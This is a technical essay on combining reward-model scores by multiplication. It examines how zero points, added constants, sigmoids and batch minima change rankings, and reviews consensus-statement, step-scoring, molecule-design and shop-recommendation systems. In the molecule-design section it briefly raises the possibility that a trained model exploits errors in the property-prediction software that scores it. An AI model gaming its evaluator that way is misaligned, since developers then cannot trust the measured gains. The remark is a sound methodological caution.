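The ratio of two marginal weights is an exchange rate. With 2 added to every score, a point of harmlessness is worth 6 points of helpfulness at A but only 0.3 at C. *GTAlign* presents this variation as an advantage of its product, because gains to the better-off party count for less and training concentrates on the worse-off one. But the rates can become extreme. With constants of 20 and 1.5, a point of harmlessness at A is worth 48 points of helpfulness, and a developer who chose the constants only to make the scores positive may never notice.

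Something similar happened to the Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of life expectancy, schooling and income. The index was the arithmetic mean of three normalised indicators until 2010, and has been their geometric mean since then (Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2012) points out that the change greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users won't realise this.

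NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) puts the implied value of an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and $8,800 in Qatar. Because the index is a geometric mean, an extra dollar raises it a lot when income is very low, so a year of life is worth few dollars. The 51-cent value follows from the formula, though presumably nobody at the United Nations would defend it.

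Marginal weights also determine how much an error in a score matters. Suppose A's harmlessness score could be off by half a point in either direction. With a constant of 2, A's product could then range from 3 to 9, a factor of 3. The factor is 2.7 for exponentials and 2.1 for the sigmoid at 0. A sigmoid's weight never exceeds 1, so it never magnifies an error more than an exponential with a temperature of 1 does. The weight for an added constant has no upper limit. With 1.5 added to harmlessness and 20 to helpfulness, A's product could range from 0 to 24 with the same error.

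*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in training. It tried weights proportional to

$$\frac{1}{V_i - n_i + \delta},$$

where $V_i$ is the estimated value for objective $i$, $n_i$ is a low reference value and $\delta$ is a small constant. This is the marginal weight for an added constant, with $c_i = \delta - n_i$. When $V_i$ was close to $n_i$, small estimation errors produced large, unstable weights. Limiting the weights helped, but training then no longer maximised a Nash product.

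The paper also attributes the problem to the training algorithm, PPO, which limits the size of each update on the assumption that the weights stay fixed. It gives no figures for these trials. The values were estimates of future reward made while the agent was still learning, so the problem may be milder for someone who uses a finished reward model to pick the best of several samples.

### Shifts and changes of unit

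Suppose a retrained helpfulness model scores every response to this prompt 5 points higher. Its predicted preferences and the ranking by exponentials stay the same. Adding 2 to every score, however, now makes C beat B by 32.5 to 26.2. With sigmoids, the winner depends on the reference. If the reference is the number 0, C wins by 0.94 to 0.77. If it is a response that used to score 0, that response now scores 5, so the shift cancels and B still wins. Subtracting the lowest score also cancels the shift.

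Suppose that the retrained model's helpfulness scores are half the original ones, perhaps because its labellers were less consistent. The weighted sum becomes 1 for A, 1.8 for B and 2.75 for C, so exponentiating now favours C instead of A. This switch happens once the scores fall to just under 89% of their original size. With a constant of 2, C beats B by 8.75 to 8.32, having overtaken it when the scores fell to 57%. With the sigmoid at 0, B still leads C by 0.50 to 0.42, and C overtakes it only when the scores fall to about 26%.

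Halving the scores doesn't change the order of B and C under the sigmoid because the sigmoid caps the value of C's harmlessness score. Raising a score from 1.2 to 3 increases the win probability from 0.77 to 0.95, or by 24%, while the utility with a constant of 2 increases from 3.2 to 5, or by 56%. B therefore starts with a larger lead over C under the sigmoid. If B and C had been closer, halving the scores could have reversed their order under the sigmoid too.

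A known remedy for added constants is to define the constant relative to the scores. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) study how a city might choose public projects that each benefit many people. They rescale each person's utilities so that the most valuable single project is worth 1, then add a constant to each person's utility and multiply the results. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021) does the same when dividing items among people, and interprets the constant as a head start worth a fixed share of each person's favourite item.

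In the example, the helpfulness constant would fall from 2 to 1 when the scores halve, and B would still beat C by 5.12 to 3.75. Fain and colleagues can divide their utilities by the largest one because those utilities have a natural zero. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so a developer would have to base the constant on a difference, such as the gap between two fixed responses. This would correct for a change in the scores' unit but not for a shift in the scores.

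### Adding a hopeless response

Subtracting the lowest score makes B the winner, because A has the lowest harmlessness score and C has the lowest helpfulness score, so both have a product of zero. Adding D lowers both minima to −20, so every utility becomes the raw score plus 20 and A wins. D has to score below about −9.07 on both to change the winner, which is the same switching point as for an added constant.

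The ranking can also depend on the batch when scores are added instead of multiplied. Relative utilitarianism, for example, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. With the three responses, A and C tie at 1 and B gets 0.93. Adding D to the batch puts A ahead of C, 1.826 to 1.813. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) finds that independence of irrelevant alternatives is the only one of its axioms that this way of ranking has to violate.

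*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a recommendation system for an online shop, combines two conversions. Its reward models score a page of products and videos for clicks, orders and sales. For these scores, the system:

1. exponentiates them,
2. subtracts the lowest value among the 32 pages sampled for the same request,
3. divides by the range,
4. raises anything below 0.0001 to that floor.

It then multiplies the results and a score for repeat purchases, using tuned exponents. If a model gives every page the same score, all of that model's values equal the floor, so they don't affect the ranking or make every product zero.

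Applied to A, B and C with equal exponents, this method favours B, since A and C are each at the floor on one property. But it takes a much less extreme D to change the winner. With D at −3 on both properties, A already wins. The marginal weight, away from the floor, shows why:

$$\frac{d}{dr}\log\big(e^{r}-e^{m}\big) = \frac{1}{1-e^{-(r-m)}},$$

where $m$ is the lowest score in the group. The weight is enormous just above the minimum but is only 1.05 three points higher, and from there on the method is almost a plain sum. One bad response in the group is therefore enough to remove most of the penalty for imbalance among the rest.

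### What each conversion leaves to the developer

A sigmoid can take its reference from a fixed response, such as a standard refusal, or from a percentile of sampled scores. A reward model gives the fixed response the same score every time, whereas the percentile has sampling error. If the scores are normally distributed, the median of 64 samples has a standard error of about 0.16 standard deviations. The percentile also changes when the developer retrains the policy that supplies the samples.

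If the developer takes the percentile from the candidates instead of from separate samples, a new candidate can change the ranking, though a median is much steadier than a minimum. The median score of A, B and C is 1.2 on both properties. Adding D lowers the medians only to 0.35 and 0.1, but B still wins.

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) classifies the sum, the product and a ranking by the worst-off person according to whether they depend on the zero and unit of each person's scale. The table applies both tests to the conversions and adds a third, whether the existing responses keep their order when a new one is added. It assumes the developer ranks single responses to one prompt by the product of their converted scores. "Yes" means the order of the existing responses always stays the same.

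| Conversion | Survives a shift of one model's scores? | Survives a change in one model's unit? | Survives a new candidate response? | What the developer has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Yes | No, unless the temperature changes too | Yes | A temperature for each model |
| Sigmoid, fixed number as reference | No | No | Yes | A number for each model |
| Sigmoid, fixed response as reference | Yes | No | Yes | A response for each prompt |
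| Sigmoid, sampled percentile as reference | Yes | No | Yes, if the samples are separate from the candidates | A policy to sample from, a percentile and a sample size |
| Counted win rate | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the samples are separate from the candidates | A policy to sample from and a sample size |
| Added constant | No | No, unless the constant changes too | Yes | A constant for each model |
| Lowest score subtracted | Yes | Yes | No | Which responses belong to the batch |
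| Exponential, then rescaled within the group (*OneTrans-GSR*) | Yes | No | No | A group size, a floor and exponents |
| Gain over a fixed response | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it can only rank responses that beat the fixed one on every model | A response for each prompt |

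## What have systems that multiply learned scores done, and what did tests show?

A developer who multiplies scores has to choose a zero for each one, but published systems don't always report the choice. One example is a DeepMind system that writes statements for groups of people to agree on. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked groups of four or five people in the UK to write short opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then wrote 16 candidate statements based on the opinions. A reward model scored every candidate separately for each participant. The system combined these scores and chose the candidate with the highest total welfare, which it calculated as

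$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the average score (the utilitarian rule). As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean (the Nash rule), and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes the lowest score (the egalitarian rule). This is Moulin's family of sums of powers again, with $p = 1-\alpha$.

The scores were logit scores. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and Bakker and colleagues turned the ratings into 10,434 pairwise preferences, leaving out pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less. The reward model's input was a question, one person's opinion and a statement. Both statements in a training pair had the same question and opinion, so the arbitrary offset in the scores could depend on the question and the opinion, and each participant could have a different zero point.

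Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that preferences are comparable between participants. Their descriptions of the reward model and the welfare functions don't mention any step that makes the scores positive. The geometric mean doesn't work with negative scores, and neither do most other values of $\alpha$ (at 0.5, for instance, the formula takes square roots). Because they drew $\alpha$ at random while collecting training data, they must either have handled negative scores somehow or not had any.

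They then tested whether the rule mattered. The system picked statements under the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules, participants rated them, and the researchers computed all three kinds of welfare from the ratings. No rule's statements did best on that rule's own measure, though each should have. Only one of the nine comparisons showed a difference clearly beyond chance, and in that one the utilitarian statements had higher egalitarian welfare than the egalitarian ones.

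### Why the three rules looked alike

Bakker and colleagues suggest that this is at least partly because choosing by the average already helps the most reluctant participants, so the three rules lead to similar outcomes. Some evidence supports this. Statements chosen by the average had higher average and lowest ratings within a group than statements from the same model without the selection step or from models that were only prompted. But a better-written statement could raise everyone's rating, so this doesn't show that the three rules usually chose the same candidate. The discussion of the result doesn't include a count of how often they did.

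The test may also have been too weak to detect a difference. On about half of the questions in the main evaluation, all the participants who took a side took the same side, which leaves little room for the rules to give different results. Picking the best of 16 statements by the average, rather than taking a single sample, raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by only about 13%. Fine-tuning raised them by about 49% compared with prompting the model with examples. The difference between two ways of picking from 16 statements is probably even smaller than 13%.

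The scores' arbitrary zero points could also have contributed. For example, three participants might have scores of (1, 1, 1) for statement P and (2, 2, −0.5) for statement Q. The average favours Q, while the product and the minimum, which are supposed to protect dissenters, favour P because the third participant dislikes Q. If 5 is added to both of the third participant's scores, the reward model still predicts that this person prefers P 82% of the time, but the scores become (1, 1, 6) and (2, 2, 4.5), and all three rules choose Q.

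This could also explain why the egalitarian rule did worse on its own measure, since offsets can change which option has the highest minimum but not which has the highest average. But one surprising result in nine could easily be chance. Errors in the reward model would have a similar effect, because the minimum depends on a single prediction while an average evens out some of the errors. If the system exponentiated the scores before multiplying them, the explanation is simpler, because the Nash rule would then make the same choices as the utilitarian rule. The published description doesn't settle which of these happened.

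The scale for human ratings also needs to start at zero. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of (7, 7, 1) have a product of 49 and ratings of (4, 4, 3) have a product of 48. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same ratings would become (6, 6, 0) and (3, 3, 2), with products of 0 and 18. Nash welfare computed on a scale that starts at 1 therefore penalizes strong disagreement from one participant fairly lightly, which makes it harder to distinguish from the average.

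### Multiplying the steps of a solution

The zero is much less of a problem when a model learns from labels of right and wrong. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, work on maths problems that come with an image, such as a diagram or a table. They use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. It estimates the probability $u_t$ that step $t$ is correct, after training on 19,490 solutions with a label for every step. The method turns this probability into a reward $R_t = 2u_t - 1$, which runs from −1 to 1, and later makes it positive again with

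$$\tilde R_t = \epsilon + \frac{R_t + 1}{2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A solution's score is the geometric mean of the $\tilde R_t$.

If the reward isn't changed in between, substituting $2u_t - 1$ for $R_t$ gives $\tilde R_t = \epsilon + u_t$. Adding 1 and halving recovers the original probability, apart from $\epsilon$, so the choice isn't arbitrary. A probability of zero means that a step is certainly wrong, and because one model scores all the steps, they share the same zero.

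Something does happen in between for steps that depend on the image. The method checks the solution's claims about the image against facts that another model extracted from it. It then multiplies the reward for these steps by a number $a$ between 0 and 1, which is low if the claims look unreliable. The result is

$$\tilde R_t = \epsilon + \tfrac12 + a\big(u_t - \tfrac12\big).$$

This shrinks the reward towards a probability of one half, but a product is lowest when a probability is zero, so the shrinking can raise a bad solution's score. For example, a solution might have five steps, four with a probability of 0.9 and one, the only step that depends on the image, with a probability of 0.1. The geometric mean is 0.58. If the claims about the image are also doubtful and $a$ is 0.1, the bad step's value rises from 0.1 to 0.46 and the geometric mean rises to 0.79. Multiplying the probability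 itself by $a$ would have lowered the score.

The small constant matters more when the method combines the claims. Each claim gets a support score between 0 and 1, and the overall reliability $r$ is the geometric mean of these scores after adding $10^{-6}$ to each. The factor is $a = \sigma(10(r - 0.5))$. If nine of ten claims have full support and one has none, $r$ is 0.25 and $a$ is 0.08, so the method largely ignores the rewards for image-dependent steps. With a constant of 0.01, $r$ would be 0.64 and $a$ would be 0.80, so the method would keep most of those rewards. Wang, Guan and colleagues introduce the constant for numerical stability, but it also determines how much one unsupported claim lowers the factor.

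One test compared the geometric mean with four other ways of scoring a solution. For each problem, a model from the InternVL2.5 family wrote eight solutions, and each scoring method picked one. The table gives the overall percentage of correct answers for three model sizes.

| Rule for picking a solution | 8 billion parameters | 26 billion | 38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 32.8 | 37.2 | 45.4 |
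| Geometric mean of step scores | **41.7** | **46.8** | **55.2** |
| How far the solution gets before its first error | 41.3 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| Share of steps with a positive reward | 41.0 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Points for unbroken runs of correct steps | 40.7 | 45.4 | 54.0 |
| Weighted average of rewards, with more weight on later steps | 39.5 | 44.0 | 52.5 |

The geometric mean also came first on each of the five benchmarks in the comparison, at every model size. But using any sensible rule matters far more than which one is used. The geometric mean's lead over the next-best rule is only about half a point, and the comparison has no error bars.

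The comparison also gives little evidence about whether multiplying works better than adding. The weighted average is the only rule in it that adds up the rewards without reducing them to right or wrong, and it gives the tenth step ten times the weight of the first. Those weights may explain its poor result. A plain average would have been a fairer test of adding.

Taking the root is necessary here because solutions differ in length. Ten steps with a probability of 0.85 each have a product of 0.20, while five steps at 0.8 have a product of 0.33. Without the root, the shorter solution would score higher even though its steps have lower probabilities.

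### Taking the zero from a target

Drug designers often start with a molecule that is good in some respects and want to improve the others. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, trained language models to do this, using software that predicts properties such as toxicity. Each property has a margin $\Delta$, the smallest change that counts. If a property needs to increase, its score is

$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{5}{\Delta}(v - T)\Big),$$

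where $v$ is the new molecule's value and the target $T$ is the old value plus $\Delta$. (The paper gives the steepness as proportional to $5/\Delta$, and the figures here take it as exactly that.)

A molecule with the old value scores 0.007, one that reaches the target scores 0.5, and one that goes a full margin further scores 0.993. The starting molecule therefore has almost zero utility, much like the disagreement point in Nash's theory. But a property that gets worse still has a small positive score, so two worsened properties can't multiply into a high score. Improving a property by a fifth of the margin from its old value multiplies its score by 2.7, which gives training a usable gradient at the start, where a product of plain gains has a gradient of zero.

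Properties that are already good have to stay within one margin of their old value. Their score multiplies two sigmoids, one for each edge of that band:

$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{5}{\Delta}(U - v)\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{5}{\Delta}(v - L)\Big),$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper edges. An unchanged property scores 0.987, and one at either edge scores 0.5. A property that has moved two margins scores 0.007, even if the change was an improvement.

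The total reward is the geometric mean of all the scores. Suppose three properties need to improve. One molecule goes a full margin beyond the target on two of them and leaves the third unchanged, while another just reaches all three targets. The first molecule has the higher arithmetic mean (0.66 against 0.5) but the lower geometric mean (0.19 against 0.5).

Gao and colleagues tested the parts of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that others had already fine-tuned for the task. Success means improving the properties that need it while keeping the others stable, and strict success also requires keeping the molecule's core. Similarity to the starting molecule ranges from 0 to 1.

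| Reward used in training | Success | Strict success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean of sigmoid scores | **48.9%** | **25.1%** | **0.59** |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse than it was before, and training on the geometric mean avoided this. This is the clearest evidence among these systems that multiplying can work better than adding. However, no run used the arithmetic mean of the sigmoid scores, which might also have done well because the scores put all the properties on one scale. The targets in the reward also closely match the definition of success. Finally, the same software supplied the property values for training and evaluation, so the test can't show whether the model learned to exploit the software's errors.

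A second version of the method needs no positive scores at all. It standardises each property's scores within a group of four sampled molecules, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then applies a soft minimum:

$$A = -\log\sum_p e^{-A_p},$$

where $A_p$ is the standardised score for property $p$. The group's average serves as the zero, so any shift or change of unit in the scores cancels, at the price of making each molecule's result depend on the other three. With sigmoid scores, this version had a success rate of 47.0% on Mistral, slightly below the geometric mean's 48.9%. On a Llama model it was ahead, by 43.4% to 40.3%. Penalising the weakest property seems to matter more than whether the formula is a product.

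The sigmoids work well because the designers can name a target and a margin for each property, in units that stay the same from one molecule to the next. If they changed a property's units, they would convert the target and margin too, and every score would stay the same. A developer with a Bradley-Terry model has no such target, because the comparisons don't show how large an improvement is enough.

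### A product in a working shop

*OneTrans-GSR*, the shop recommendation system from the previous section, is the only case here with results from real customers. Its main reward models predict whether a page will get any clicks, orders or sales, with more weight on pages that got more of them. The exponential of such a model's output is roughly the odds of that outcome. Odds have a natural zero, which for clicks means that a page is certain to get none. The system loses this zero point when it subtracts the lowest value in the group.

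The researchers compared multiplying the scores with other training methods by letting the reward model score the resulting pages. Relative to the pages the shop had actually shown, multiplying raised the score for clicks by 8%, for orders by 31% and for sales by 29%. GDPO, which standardises each objective separately before combining them, raised these scores by 15%, 25% and 11%. The two methods' gap in sales is large compared with the variation between the three days of the evaluation, but their gap in orders is not. The exponents in the product are tuned weights, so different exponents could have changed the trade-off between clicks and sales.

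In a live test against the shop's previous system, sales per user rose by 2.63% and the repurchase rate by 2.03%. These gains are far smaller than those in the offline tests, and the researchers warn that the reward model's scores are not calibrated forecasts of sales. The live test also replaced several stages of the shop's ranking system at once, so the gains can't all be attributed to multiplying the scores.

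### No test changed only the zero

None of these experiments changes only the zero point of scores that are multiplied. Adding the sigmoids in *C-MORAL* raised the success rate by 9 points, but it changed the zero point, the unit and the shape of the curve together. Zhong and colleagues' simulation used a single constant. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues got worse results when they replaced their references with zero, but they used only one reward, so there were no scores to multiply.

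The missing experiment could use a set-up like the one Bakker and colleagues used, which already produces 16 statements per question and scores each statement for each participant. Without new training or human raters, a researcher could add different constants to those scores, multiply them, and count how often the winning statement changes. If it rarely changed, the choice of zero would matter little for statements like these. If it changed often, the researcher could show participants the competing winners to find out which zero led to statements they preferred.
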